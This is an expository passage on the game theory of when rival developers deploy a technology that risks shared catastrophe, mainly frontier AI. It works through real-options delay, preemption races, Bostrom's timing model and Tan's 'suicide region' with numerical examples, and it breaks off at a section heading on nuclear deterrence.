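# Strategic timing and the value of delay in races with shared catastrophe risk

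## The question and the ideas it rests on

Strategic timing is the part of game theory that studies when to act if the best moment for one party depends on when another acts. Two firms choosing launch dates for competing phones face this problem, and so do two developers of a technology that might ruin them both. The developers' problem is harder because the one that holds back may be ruined anyway.

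Suppose two such developers have each finished their technology and could deploy it tomorrow. If the technology works, whoever deploys first collects a large prize. If it fails, it ruins both developers, including one that didn't deploy. Neither knows for certain whether it will work. What does each developer gain by waiting a year?

Most of the recent modeling has advanced artificial intelligence in mind. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He thought he would. Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement to slow down together was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), opens with this exchange and examines why such coordination is hard.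 By September Amodei was arguing publicly for pacing, which means holding development to the speed at which safety advances. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a second paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), takes up that proposal. The same structure arises wherever there is a big prize for being first and a disaster would also harm those who didn't cause it. The finance scholar Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, suggests that autonomous weapons, weapons in space and some kinds of synthetic biology may share it.

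### What a year's wait does

A delay has four effects. It helps to consider them separately because they can work against each other and a developer can have some without the others.

**The technology may become safer.** Engineers can spend the year finding and fixing faults. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the situation to that of a heart patient who puts off a risky operation in the hope that surgeons will develop a safer method. Tan models the chance that deployment goes safely after τ years of safety research as 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the rate at which researchers learn. If λ is 0.2 a year, a value chosen purely for illustration, one year of research gives an 18% chance of safety, five years give 63%, and ten years give 86%. The second five years therefore add only 23 percentage points, compared with 63 for the first five. The formula overstates the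 benefit of waiting in one respect, because it counts every year of delay as a year of safety research. A developer that waited without doing research would learn much less.

**Information may arrive.** This is easy to mistake for the safety effect, but a test repairs nothing. It only helps the developer find out whether the thing it already has is dangerous, and the finding is worth something only if a bad result would change the decision. In the model of Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, a firm that holds back for one period can run beta tests, which are trials before full release and which give imperfect signals about safety. It can also watch what happens to a rival that has already released. (Watching a rival is a fine way to learn about disasters that the watcher survives.)

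**The benefits come later.** Bostrom's patient spends the waiting time ill, and may die before the better method exists. Bostrom also points out that about 170,000 people die every day, some of them from conditions that a successful technology might cure. A company usually loses less by waiting, and its loss takes the form of discounting, since money next year is worth less than money now. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes a discount rate of 0.25% a month, or about 3% a year. At that rate a prize of 50 that arrives in a year is worth about 48.5 today, so discounting alone gives a company little reason to rush.

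**The rival may move first.** This is the only effect of delay that a developer with no competitors doesn't face. How much it matters depends on what second place is worth. If second place were worth as much as first, developers would have little reason to race. Choi and colleagues list several reasons why an early AI firm might keep its lead: its users generate data that improve the product, the better product draws more users, and customers who have built the product into their work find it costly to switch. Tan supposes an extreme case, in which the second developer to reach the goal gets approximately nothing.

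A developer with no rivals would wait as long as the added safety and information were worth more than the lost time. A rival complicates this calculation. A year of careful research makes a developer's own technology safer, but it does little for that developer if the rival deploys a less careful version in the third month.

### The vocabulary

An *irreversible choice* is one that nobody can undo at a reasonable cost. For example, a company that has built a nuclear power station cannot recover the construction money if demand for electricity is lower than expected. Irreversibility makes delay valuable because a developer that waits today can still deploy next year, but cannot undo a deployment. Models differ on which choice is permanent. In Tan's model, deployment is permanent and ends the game. Choi and colleagues let a firm withdraw a product that turns out to be unsafe. In *Racing to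 Ruin*, stopping is permanent, so a firm that halts development can never restart.

The *expected value* of a choice is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its chance. Bostrom gives a simple example. Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average, that a successful launch of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would raise this to 1,400 years, and that a failed launch would kill everyone at once. If x is the chance of failure, launching gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 whenever x is below about 97%. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, and here compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom considers launching a bit later, with a smaller x, in the next step of the analysis.

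The *leader* is the developer that deploys first, and the *follower* is the one that has not yet deployed at that point. A developer that deploys in March while its rival is still testing is the leader, even if the rival has better technology. But in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms keep developing over time, the leader is the firm with the higher capability. *Preemption* means acting earlier than one would alone, so that a rival does not act first.

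When the expected value of each party's action depends on what the other does, the rule "choose the action with the highest expected value" isn't enough to tell either one what to do. The standard solution is the *Nash equilibrium*. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) defines it as a situation in which no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs.

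Two gas stations stand on opposite sides of a road. If both charge a high price, each earns 10 a day. If both charge a low price, each earns 5. If only one cuts its price, it earns 12 and the other earns 3. Both charging the low price is a Nash equilibrium, because a station that raised its price alone would drop from 5 to 3. Both charging the high price is not an equilibrium, because either station could go from 10 to 12 by undercutting the other. An equilibrium can therefore be worse for everyone than another possible outcome, as it is here, where the owners earn 5 each although both know they could have earned 10. In *Award ceremony speech*, presenting the 1994 economics prize to John Nash, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, Mäler gave trade wars and excessive pollution as examples of individually rational behavior that is irrational for the group.

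A Nash equilibrium can also depend on an empty threat. In Selten's example, which Econlib, an online economics library, retells, a chain store threatens a price war against any newcomer. With made-up numbers for a single town, the chain earns 5 if the newcomer stays away, 2 if the newcomer enters and they share the market, and 0 in a price war. The newcomer earns 0 by staying away, 2 by sharing and −1 in a war. If the newcomer believes the threat and stays away, neither side can gain by changing its plan alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and the chain never has to fight. But if the newcomer entered anyway, the chain would share the market, because it would earn 2 by sharing and 0 by fighting.

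A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in which each player's plan is its best choice from every point the game could reach, including the points the plan is meant to prevent. In the single town, the only such equilibrium is the one in which the newcomer enters and the chain shares the market. (The analysis is more complicated with many towns, because a ruinous price war in one might scare newcomers away from the rest.) The requirement matters a great deal for races, where a developer might promise to stop if its rival stops, or threaten to deploy at once if its rival speeds up. The rival should believe such a promise or threat only if the developer would still want to carry it out when the time came.

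The *hazard rate* of an event is the chance per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan gives the example of a hazard of 1% a month that lasts for a year. Adding up the months gives a cumulative hazard H of 0.12, and the chance of a catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−H), or about 11%. This is slightly below 12% because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has happened yet. The hazard rate suits danger that builds up month by month instead of arriving all at once on the day of deployment. When danger builds up this way, delay can raise the total risk. Gan separates the danger of taking a new step in capability from the danger of having a model of a given capability in use. Going slowly gives safety researchers more time before each step, but it also means more months spent at each level. If safety research accomplishes little in those months,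 the delay only lengthens the developer's exposure.

A *shared catastrophe*, or ruin, is a disaster that does equal damage to every developer, whoever caused it. If an engineered virus escapes from one of two competing laboratories and starts a pandemic, the other laboratory's staff and customers are at risk too, however careful that laboratory was. In an ordinary business failure, by contrast, a firm that launches a bad product loses what it spent, and its competitor may benefit. Gan assumes that a catastrophe at any one AI company destroys the stakes of all of them. Choi and colleagues instead assume that a catastrophe harms society at large and that the firm responsible pays for part of the harm through legal liability.

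### One example in numbers

Five quantities are enough to describe the two developers' situation. They follow Tan's setup, except that Tan writes π where p stands below.

- V is the prize if deployment is safe.
- I is what the leader spends in order to deploy, and it is gone whatever happens next.
- D is the loss that a catastrophe inflicts on each developer.
- S is the follower's share of the prize, from 0 to 1, and the leader keeps the rest.
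- p is the chance that deployment causes no catastrophe. It may rise with research time.

Let V = 50, I = 10, D = 1000 and S = 0. These values are illustrative, and the choice of unit, which could be billions of dollars, doesn't affect the argument. Because S is zero, the winner takes everything. Once one of the developers has deployed, two outcomes are possible.

| What happens | Leader's result | Follower's result |
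|---|---|---|
| Deployment is safe | 50 − 10 = 40 | 0 |
| Deployment causes a catastrophe | −1000 − 10 = −1010 | −1000 |

The leader's expected value is p(1 − S)V − (1 − p)D − I. If p is 0.9, that comes to 45 − 100 − 10, or −65. The value is negative despite the 90% chance of success because the loss D is so large that even a 10% chance of it outweighs the expected gain from winning.

Putting a finite number on D is a simplification, and a drastic one for some disasters. Tan describes D as the money equivalent of an outcome that might have no upper limit. Fudenberg and Koh avoid the problem in both of their papers by assuming that the catastrophe wipes out the firms' future profits, so a firm can lose only what it would otherwise have earned. But this leaves out everything else about the catastrophe that a firm's owners might care about.

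### Does a larger catastrophe make a rational competitor wait?

Suppose now that D is 10,000 instead of 1000. Tan describes a widely held intuition that a large enough possible disaster ought to restrain the race, which would mean both developers are more careful. The intuition is hard to dispute for a developer with no rival.

In the last column of the table, the follower lost 1000 in the catastrophe even though it did not deploy. If the rival will deploy regardless, and catastrophe is equally likely whichever of them deploys, then holding back gives no protection, and D drops out of the comparison between leading and following. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. On this view, a developer can greatly fear the catastrophe and still see no reason to wait.

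Published models disagree about whether that is the right way to look at it. Tan concludes that it is not. Abraham and colleagues, at the policy research organization RAND, study two countries racing toward artificial general intelligence (AI that can stand in for human thinking at most tasks) and conclude that a larger shared loss can support restraint. Both arguments are short enough to check by hand. Much of the difference between them, and between other models of such races, comes from what the modelers assume about timing, observation and how the rival responds.

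The models differ in what developers choose and when. In the basic model of Abraham and colleagues, each country chooses once, before the race begins, between a baseline pace and a faster pace with less attention to risk. In Tan's model, both developers are already in the race and each can deploy at any moment. In other models, developers choose how to direct their effort instead of choosing a date. Each of Gan's companies chooses a constant share of its computing power to devote to research that makes its systems more capable. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can change its speed at any time, and can pause and resume.

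Players can respond to a rival's choice only if they observe it. In the basic RAND model, the two countries choose without knowing each other's choice. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh first assume that a firm learns immediately when a rival stops, then that it learns after a random delay. In their other paper, they consider firms whose newest capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before deployment, which is probably closer to how AI companies work.

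The assumption about how the rival responds may be the most important of these. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as a default that a developer's restraint will not change. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can expect its rival to notice and reconsider, and the rival may stop too. The firm then has a reason to wait that the other four effects leave out, because its delay can change what the rival does.

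## What waiting is worth, alone and against a rival

Waiting can be valuable even without a rival or a risk of catastrophe. Economists first worked this out for land. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied how a planner should decide on an irreversible development with uncertain future benefits. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) reduces the problem to two periods. Made-up numbers for a dam that would flood a valley show how it works.

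Suppose the dam would bring a net benefit of 5 in the first period and either 40 or −30 in the second, with equal chances, depending on how bad the environmental damage is. The second-period average is 5, so building now is worth 5 + 5 = 10. If the planner waits, they will know the size of the damage by the start of the second period and will build only if it is small. Waiting is therefore worth half of 40, or 20, and the planner should wait. An analyst who used the average would value waiting at only 5, by assuming that the planner would lose the first period's benefit and then build anyway.

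The *quasi-option value* is the difference between these two valuations of waiting, here 20 − 5 = 15. It measures what the planner gains by choosing after the news arrives instead of before. In general, it equals E[max{B(0), B(1)}] − max{E[B(0)], E[B(1)]}, where B(1) and B(0) are the second-period benefits with and without the dam, and E is the average over possible outcomes. It can't be negative, because the planner can ignore useless news.

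According to the OECD, this value exists only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If the planner could remove the dam for free, for example, it would make sense to build at once and remove it if the damage proved too great. The learning condition is easier to overlook. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. If the planner could discover the damage only by building the dam, the planner would learn nothing by waiting.

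Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in the textbook *Investment under Uncertainty*, measure a slightly different quantity, the option value of delay, which is how much better off a decision-maker is for being able to postpone at all. For the dam it is 20 − 10 = 10, because the planner's best choice without the chance to learn was to build now, which is worth 10. The earlier measure gives 15, although Fisher argues that the two are equivalent. The difference of 5 is the first-period benefit, which the planner gives up by waiting. The two measures agree when even an analyst who ignored the coming information would have waited.

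### How much an investment should be worth before a firm makes it

News about most investments arrives continuously, not all at once at the start of a second period. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) solved this version of the problem, and Dixit and Pindyck made the solution standard. A firm can pay I at any time for a project whose value, V, changes by random percentages from day to day. The volatility, σ, measures the size of these changes. The interest rate is r, and δ is the income the firm misses each year by not yet owning the project, as a fraction of V.

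The traditional rule is to invest as soon as V exceeds I. The real-options rule is to invest only when V reaches a higher threshold,

V* = bI/(b − 1),

where b is the root above 1 of ½σ²b(b − 1) + (r − δ)b − r = 0.

The threshold V* follows from two conditions. Before the firm invests, its opportunity is worth AV^b, where A is an unknown constant. At the threshold, the firm must be indifferent between keeping the opportunity and using it, so AV*^b = V* − I. The two sides must also have the same slope there, so bAV*^(b−1) = 1. Otherwise the firm could do better by moving the threshold slightly. Combining the two conditions gives V*/b = V* − I, which rearranges to the rule V* = bI/(b − 1).

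Let r = δ = 0.04 and σ = 0.2. The equation becomes 0.02 × b(b − 1) = 0.04, so b = 2 and V* = 2I. A project that costs 10 has to be worth 20 before the firm should invest. If it is worth 15 today, investing now yields a profit of 5, while the opportunity to invest later is worth about 5.6. Although V has no tendency to grow with these numbers, the firm gains from waiting because it can invest if V goes up and walk away if V goes down. Greater volatility makes waiting more valuable, so the threshold rises to 37 at σ = 0.4 and falls to 14 at σ = 0.1.

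### When time buys safety

For a developer of a dangerous technology, waiting also lowers the chance of catastrophe. In the running example, the prize V is again fixed at 50, the cost I is 10 and the damage D from a catastrophe is 1000. The chance of safe deployment after T years of research is p(T) = 1 − e^(−mT), with m = 0.5, which is Tan's formula with faster learning than in the earlier illustration. That chance is 39% after one year, 92% after five and 99.3% after ten. The developer has no rival and discounts the future at r = 0.05.

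Deploying at date T is worth e^(−rT)[pV − (1 − p)D − I] today. The best date is the one at which a little more delay neither raises nor lowers this value:

p'(V + D) = r[pV − (1 − p)D − I].

The left side is what another moment of research adds. It raises the chance of safety at the rate p', and each bit of probability that moves from ruin to safety is worth V + D, because the developer both wins the prize and avoids the loss. The right side is the cost of receiving the whole payoff later. With this particular p, the solution is

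T* = (1/m) × ln[(m + r)(V + D) / (r(V − I))].

| Size of the catastrophe, D | Best date to deploy | Chance of failure at that date | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 years | 7.3% | 28.0 |
| 1000 | 11.3 years | 0.35% | 20.6 |
| 10,000 | 15.8 years | 0.04% | 16.5 |

A developer on its own should wait longer when the possible disaster is larger. With D = 1000, it waits about six years longer than it would with no catastrophe. Those six years cut the expected loss from ruin from about 73 to about 3.5, which is where the hedging value of waiting comes from. Multiplying D by ten adds another four and a half years. The wait grows with the logarithm of D because each year of research removes the same fraction of the remaining risk.

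The developer also waits well after deployment becomes profitable. With D = 1000, the expected value of deploying turns positive after 6.5 years, when the chance of failure has dropped to 3.8%. A developer that deployed then would gain nothing on average, so the entire value of 20.6 comes from the next five years of waiting.

These results assume that research keeps removing risk at the same rate for more than a decade, which is optimistic. If learning is slower, with m = 0.2, the best date moves from 11.3 years to 24.4. The best dates are this late because the results also assume that the developer loses only interest by waiting.

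### Bostrom's timing model

Waiting is much more harmful in Bostrom's timing model, because people die while they wait. The model replaces the 40 remaining years in the earlier example with a constant 2.5% annual risk of death before launch, and the 1,400 years with an annual risk of 1 in 1,400 after a successful launch. The chance of failure starts at x₀ and shrinks by a fixed fraction each year as safety research progresses.

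Expected remaining years of life, if the launch happens at date t, have two parts. One is the time that people can expect to live before the launch. The other is 1,400 years multiplied by the chance of being alive at t and by the chance that the launch succeeds. Write m₀ and m₁ for the hazards of death before and after a successful launch, and s for the continuous rate at which risk declines. The best date is then

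t* = (1/s) × ln[x₀(m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately, if this comes out negative. Some of the results, for a range of starting risks, are as follows.

| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
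| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very fast and very slow safety progress tend to favor an early launch. Fast progress soon makes the risk too small to justify waiting longer, while with slow progress the deaths during the wait outweigh the gain in safety. The result for slow progress is the opposite of the lone developer's case, where slower learning meant a longer wait, because people in Bostrom's model are already dying before the launch.

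Rearranging the formula shows that the best policy is to launch once the chance of failure has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s), whatever it was at the start. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, that level is almost 19%. The lone developer in the running example deploys at a risk of only about a third of one percent.

Bostrom tries many variations. Discounting future years of life at 3% lengthens some of the delays. With a 50% initial risk and 1% yearly progress, for example, the best choice changes from launching now to waiting 29 years, because the centuries of extra life after a success count for less. In another version, safety research speeds up once the finished system exists, because researchers can then study it directly. Bostrom supposes that risk falls from that point at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that.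 In one such scenario the best pause is 1.3 years for an initial risk of either 20% or 50%. In many of these scenarios it's best both to pause and to reach the finished system sooner than planned ("swift to harbor, slow to berth", in Bostrom's summary), because the most productive period for safety research starts there.

Haggstrom, a mathematician who has written on AI risk, objects in *Full speed ahead!* to what this calculation leaves out. Haggstrom argues that many people care about future generations, and that most would refuse a large chance of being killed soon in exchange for a chance of living a thousand years. Haggstrom also thinks that something this momentous requires the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

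The part of this objection about future generations greatly changes the numbers. In a comment on the forum where Bostrom's paper appeared, a reader recomputed the delays for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for later generations. With a 20% initial risk and 10% yearly progress, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years, while expected lifespan fell only from 1,120 years to 1,008. By Bostrom's formula for risk, the longer wait lowers the chance of extinction from about 19% to about 6%. The case for an early launch is therefore fragile, because life expectancy changes slowly around the best date and a modest concern for anything else can move that date by a decade.

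Bostrom says the analysis covers only one moral perspective and doesn't by itself support any policy, and he warns readers not to take the exact numbers too seriously. He also acknowledges that nobody controls the date. A front-runner could spend its lead on extra precautions, but its pause would end when a competitor caught up. He puts current leads at a few months, which is shorter than several of the best delays in the table.

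### A rival that can move first

Setting D = 0 and keeping the other numbers removes the catastrophe for now and isolates the effect of a rival. If a deployment fails, the leader loses its 10 and nobody else is harmed. Two identical developers do safety research at the same speed, and each can see whether the other has deployed. The first to deploy takes the whole prize if its technology works.

| Date of first deployment | Chance that it works | Leader's value today | Follower's value today |
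|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 years | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 year | 39% | 9.2 | 0 |
| 2 years | 63% | 19.5 | 0 |
| 5.2 years | 93% | 28.0 | 0 |
| 8 years | 98% | 26.2 | 0 |

A developer on its own would deploy after 5.2 years. If one of two rivals plans to do this, the other can deploy a week earlier, with almost the same chance of success, and take the whole prize. Expecting that, the first would rather deploy a week earlier still. The same reasoning applies at every date when leading is worth more than following, so deployment moves earlier until the two are worth the same. They are equal at about five months, when the technology has a 20% chance of working and the expected prize only just covers the cost. Competition therefore reduces the value of the opportunity from 28 to zero.

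Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, established this logic for two firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. In their model, the technology gets cheaper over time, and a firm that doesn't adopt first can adopt later. The leader curve gives the value of adopting first at each date, assuming the rival then responds optimally. The follower curve gives the value of letting the rival adopt at that date and then choosing the best time to follow. Early on, the technology is so expensive that following is better, but later the leader curve rises above the follower curve. The first adoption takes place where the curves cross, because if a firm planned to adopt first after that point, its rival would gain by adopting slightly earlier. At the crossing, both firms expect the same profit, which economists call *rent equalization*.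 Fudenberg and Tirole also found that this equality doesn't generally hold in races among more than two firms.

The leader and the follower can expect equal profits that are above zero. If the follower in the earlier two-developer example receives a fifth of the prize (S = 0.2) without paying anything, leading is worth 40p − 10 and following is worth 10p. These are equal when p is one third, after about ten months, and each developer then expects 3.3. If S is 0.4, leading is worth 30p − 10 and following is worth 20p, so leading is never better, however long the research continues. Each developer would then prefer the other to go first, so there is no longer a race, and the danger is that both wait too long.

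Undercutting also requires that each firm can see and react to what the other has done. In earlier models, firms fixed their adoption dates in advance and couldn't respond to each other. Smirnov and Wait note in *Blocking Entry in a Timing Game* that the leader can earn more than the follower in that case, while in Fudenberg and Tirole's model preemption can eliminate that advantage. If a firm has committed itself to adopting in year two, its threat to do so is credible, and its rival will plan around that date.

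### When both firms adopt late

Fudenberg and Tirole show that preemption isn't inevitable. If the gain from going first is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms adopt together, at the late date that is best for them jointly.

An invented example shows why. Two firms each earn 10 a year with the old technology. If only one adopts the new technology, it earns 12 and the other drops to 9.1. If both adopt it, each earns 11. Adopting costs 30 today, and the cost falls continuously at 15% a year. The interest rate is 5%.

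If the firms adopt together, the best date is just under 12 years from now, and each gains 8.3 in today's money compared with never adopting. Neither firm has a reason to break away and adopt earlier. A firm that has fallen behind gains 1.9 a year by catching up, and after about 7.7 years the technology is cheap enough for it to do so at once, so breaking away after that date brings no period of leadership. Breaking away before then brings a few months or years of leadership at 12 a year, but the firm has to buy the technology while it is still expensive. The best such move comes after 7.3 years and is worth 7.2, less than the 8.3 from waiting.

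Racing is also an equilibrium with the same numbers. If each firm expects the other to preempt, one adopts after 2.6 years, the other follows at 7.7 years, and each gains 3.6. Both would be better off if they both waited, but a firm that expects its rival to race can't bring that about alone.

The late equilibrium depends on how much a firm can earn while it is ahead. If the only adopter earned 14 a year instead of 12, breaking away after 2.7 years would be worth 11.5, and neither firm could trust the other to wait. The two developers in the winner-takes-all example are in a much worse position, because the loser cannot take the prize back. A slow response by the follower, or none at all, makes preemption more attractive.

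### Uncertainty and competition together

So far, in the models with a rival, everyone knows how costs and chances will develop. Uncertainty makes waiting more valuable, as the real-options rule showed, so it might offset the fear of preemption, depending on how the firms compete.

Grenadier's *Option Exercise Games* (2002) studies firms that add capacity over time in a market with uncertain demand. Competition drastically reduces the value of waiting, because if one firm holds back, its competitors build instead and push the price down. Firms therefore invest close to the point where an investment just breaks even.

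Weeds (2002), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, finds that a rival can either shorten or lengthen the time a firm waits before investing. Two firms can each pay a fixed cost to start research toward the same patent, whose value fluctuates. Once a firm has started, it makes the discovery with a constant hazard rate, and the first to discover gets the patent. Starting first is therefore an advantage, but a firm that starts later may still discover first.

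In this example, research costs 10, the interest rate is 4%, and the hazard rate of discovery is 0.2 a year. The patent's value has a volatility of 0.2 and no upward or downward trend. Research then breaks even when the patent is worth 12. A firm with no rival would wait until it was worth 24. With two firms, Weeds's model implies that preemption removes nearly all of the leader's reason to wait, so the leader starts at about 12.6, barely above the break-even point, and the follower joins at about 29.

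If volatility rises to 0.5, a firm with no rival starts research when the patent is worth 59. With two firms, there is an equilibrium in which both wait longer, until it is worth 108. Once one firm starts, it might take the patent at any moment, so waiting becomes too risky for the other, which soon starts too. Each firm therefore holds off to delay the race that starting would set off. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack at a moderate pace until someone breaks away near the end.

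This delay is not necessarily good for the firms. Weeds shows that if they could plan jointly, they would start their projects one after the other, and the first would begin sooner than when both hold back out of fear. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* reports a more favorable result in a different setting, where two firms invest several times in a growing market and compete on price. If demand is volatile enough, or if the market's average growth is close to the risk-free interest rate, then in the only equilibrium both firms adopt together at the date that is best for society.

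The uncertainty may also concern the technology itself. In *Strategic Investment in Technological Innovations* (Huisman and Kort, 2003), firms can adopt the current technology or wait for a better one, without knowing when it will arrive. A firm that adopts first risks being stuck with the inferior technology while its rival adopts the improved one. This risk can turn a race to be first into a game in which the second mover does best. Adopting early would not lock in an AI developer whose first product taught it most of what it needed for the next.

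A developer undercuts because it is confident that its rival is about to move, and it can't be so confident if the rival's costs are secret. Weeds cites a model by Lambrecht and Perraudin (1997) in which each firm's cost is private. Firms in that model invest earlier than a monopolist would but later than the break-even rule suggests. Some of the value of waiting remains because a firm that waits a little longer will often find that its rival wasn't ready.

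### How people wait in practice

*Learning to Wait* (Oprea, Friedman and Anderson, 2009) tested in a laboratory whether people facing the single-investor problem follow the optimal waiting rule from these models. Each subject watched the value of an opportunity fluctuate and chose when to pay a fixed cost to seize it. The opportunity could vanish at any time. Growth, volatility and the chance of vanishing varied across four treatments. The best threshold for investing was only slightly above the cost in one treatment, moderately above it in two, and far above it in the fourth.

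Subjects facing the small gap invested close to the best threshold on average. The others invested too early, though those with more reason to wait did wait longer. By the last block of 20 periods, their thresholds had moved close to the best ones. This is encouraging for the theory, but less so for anyone who must decide only once whether to deploy a dangerous technology. The subjects learned by playing the same game many times, which a developer ruined by deploying too early could not do.

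The same three researchers, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, then added competitors in *Preemption Games* (2010). Several investors had access to one opportunity, the first to invest took all of it, and nobody knew the others' costs. Competition drastically lowered the value at which someone invested. The investor with the lowest cost usually got there first, as the theory predicts. Changes in growth and volatility, which should matter a great deal to a lone investor because they affect the value of waiting, made little difference once investors could lose the opportunity to a rival.

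Laboratory subjects play for small sums, but a field study of structural biology found a similar pattern among scientists with careers at stake. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Teams deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that records objective measures of each structure's quality. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) estimated how important each protein's structure was likely to be from what was known about the protein beforehand. They then compared that estimate with the number of competing teams, the time each team took and the quality of its structure.

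The more promising protein structures attracted more competition, and teams finished them faster but at lower quality. Harder proteins might explain the lower quality, but not the faster work. Hill and Stein also found that the relationship between importance and poor quality was weaker among scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first, which makes it more likely that racing was responsible. Teams took the least care on the projects where care mattered most, even though a poor structure posed no danger to the rival laboratory.

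## Equal and unequal chances of ruin

In Tan's model, unlike in the protein race, one competitor's failure ruins its rival too. In *The Suicide Region* (first version December 2025), Tan set out to explain why the United States and China were speeding up their investment in AI while acknowledging that it might end in catastrophe. Real-options theory predicts that so much uncertainty should lead to delay. Tan's explanation, revised in May 2026, is that waiting gives no protection against a disaster that reaches everyone.

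### How the loss cancels

Once one developer deploys, the leader and the follower can expect

L = (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

F = SpV − (1 − p)D.

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − p)D, appears in both lines. To find the prize at which a developer would be equally happy in either role, Tan sets them equal:

(1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I = SpV − (1 − p)D

(1 − 2S)pV = I

V = I/((1 − 2S)p).

D has dropped out. This is the cancellation effect, and the prize in the last line is the *preemption threshold*, above which leading beats following. (If S is one half or more, there is no such threshold, because following is always better.)

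In the running example, with V = 50, I = 10, D = 1000, S = 0 and p = 0.9, leading is worth −65 and following is worth −100. A developer that expects its rival to deploy is therefore 35 better off if it deploys first. If D is 10,000, leading is worth −965 and following −1000, and the difference is still 35.

The loss from a catastrophe drops out of each developer's comparison between leading and following because the developer faces the same loss, with the same probability, either way. Tan's explanation is that the loss appears identically in both players' payoffs, which is slightly misleading because the two don't have to suffer equally. If one would lose 1000 in a catastrophe and the other 100, each loss would still drop out of that developer's own comparison. Fudenberg and Koh have a parallel result for firms that choose their speed. If one firm slows down while an equally advanced rival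 keeps racing, the hazard rate doesn't change.

Without the risk of catastrophe, the winner-takes-all race between two identical developers ended after about five months. Restoring D = 1000 doesn't change this date, since leading and following are still worth the same when pV = I. But the 80% chance of failure at that point is now a chance of ruin, so each developer expects to lose about 800. A lone developer would wait 11.3 years. Tan doesn't calculate dates and compares the two roles only when someone is about to deploy.

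### The suicide region

Leading can be better than following and still be a losing proposition. The leader expects to gain only if the prize is above the break-even threshold, which Tan calls the survival threshold:

V = (I + (1 − p)D)/((1 − S)p).

A planner who cared about both developers would add their payoffs. The sum is pV − 2(1 − p)D − I, which counts the catastrophe twice and leaves out S, because how the developers divide the prize doesn't affect the total. The planner's threshold is therefore (I + 2(1 − p)D)/p.

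| Threshold | What is true above it | Prize, when p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Leading beats following | 11.1 |
| Break-even | The leader expects to gain | 122.2 |
| Planner's | The two developers together expect to gain | 233.3 |

The suicide region is the range between the first two thresholds, here from 11.1 to 122.2. A prize of 50 lies well inside it. If the prize were 5, neither developer would want to go first. A prize of 150 would be outside the region, but deployment would still be bad for the pair, because the leader would expect to gain 25 and the follower would expect to lose 100.

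Tan's proofs contain two slips, neither of which affects the main conclusion. One is in the condition for the region to exist. Tan says that D must exceed ((1 − 2S)pV − I)/(1 − p), but this depends on V, and neither threshold does. Requiring the preemption threshold to be below the break-even threshold gives instead

D > IS/((1 − 2S)(1 − p)).

If the winner takes everything, a catastrophe of any size creates a suicide region. If the follower gets a fifth of the prize, D must exceed about 33 to create one. With S = 0, Tan's expression instead gives how large D must be before a particular prize falls inside the region, which is 350 for a prize of 50.

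The other slip is a lost minus sign. Tan defines the width of the region as the preemption threshold minus the break-even threshold and says that it grows with D, but that difference is negative and falls as D rises. The break-even threshold minus the preemption threshold does grow, from 111 when D is 1,000 to 1,111 when D is 10,000.

The preemption threshold stays at 11.1 throughout this growth, so a larger catastrophe does not make deployment more likely. With the larger catastrophe, prizes between 122 and 1,122 no longer justify the risk to the leader, but the developers still race for them.

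The break-even threshold is also a low standard for deploying, since the lone developer did best by waiting well beyond it. Tan's planner deploys as soon as the total payoff is positive, but a planner who chose the best date would wait 12.7 years. Tan's thresholds therefore understate how premature competitive deployment is.

Tan argues that the AI race of 2024 and 2025 fits the model, because the United States and China accelerated just as experts were raising the alarm. This is weak evidence, because governments that didn't believe the experts would have thought they were well above break-even and accelerated too. The assumption that second place is worth nothing is also open to doubt. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether winning would allow complete domination over the losers. If the follower's share in the running example were 39% or more, leading would no longer be better than following.

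### The contrast with nuclear deterrence

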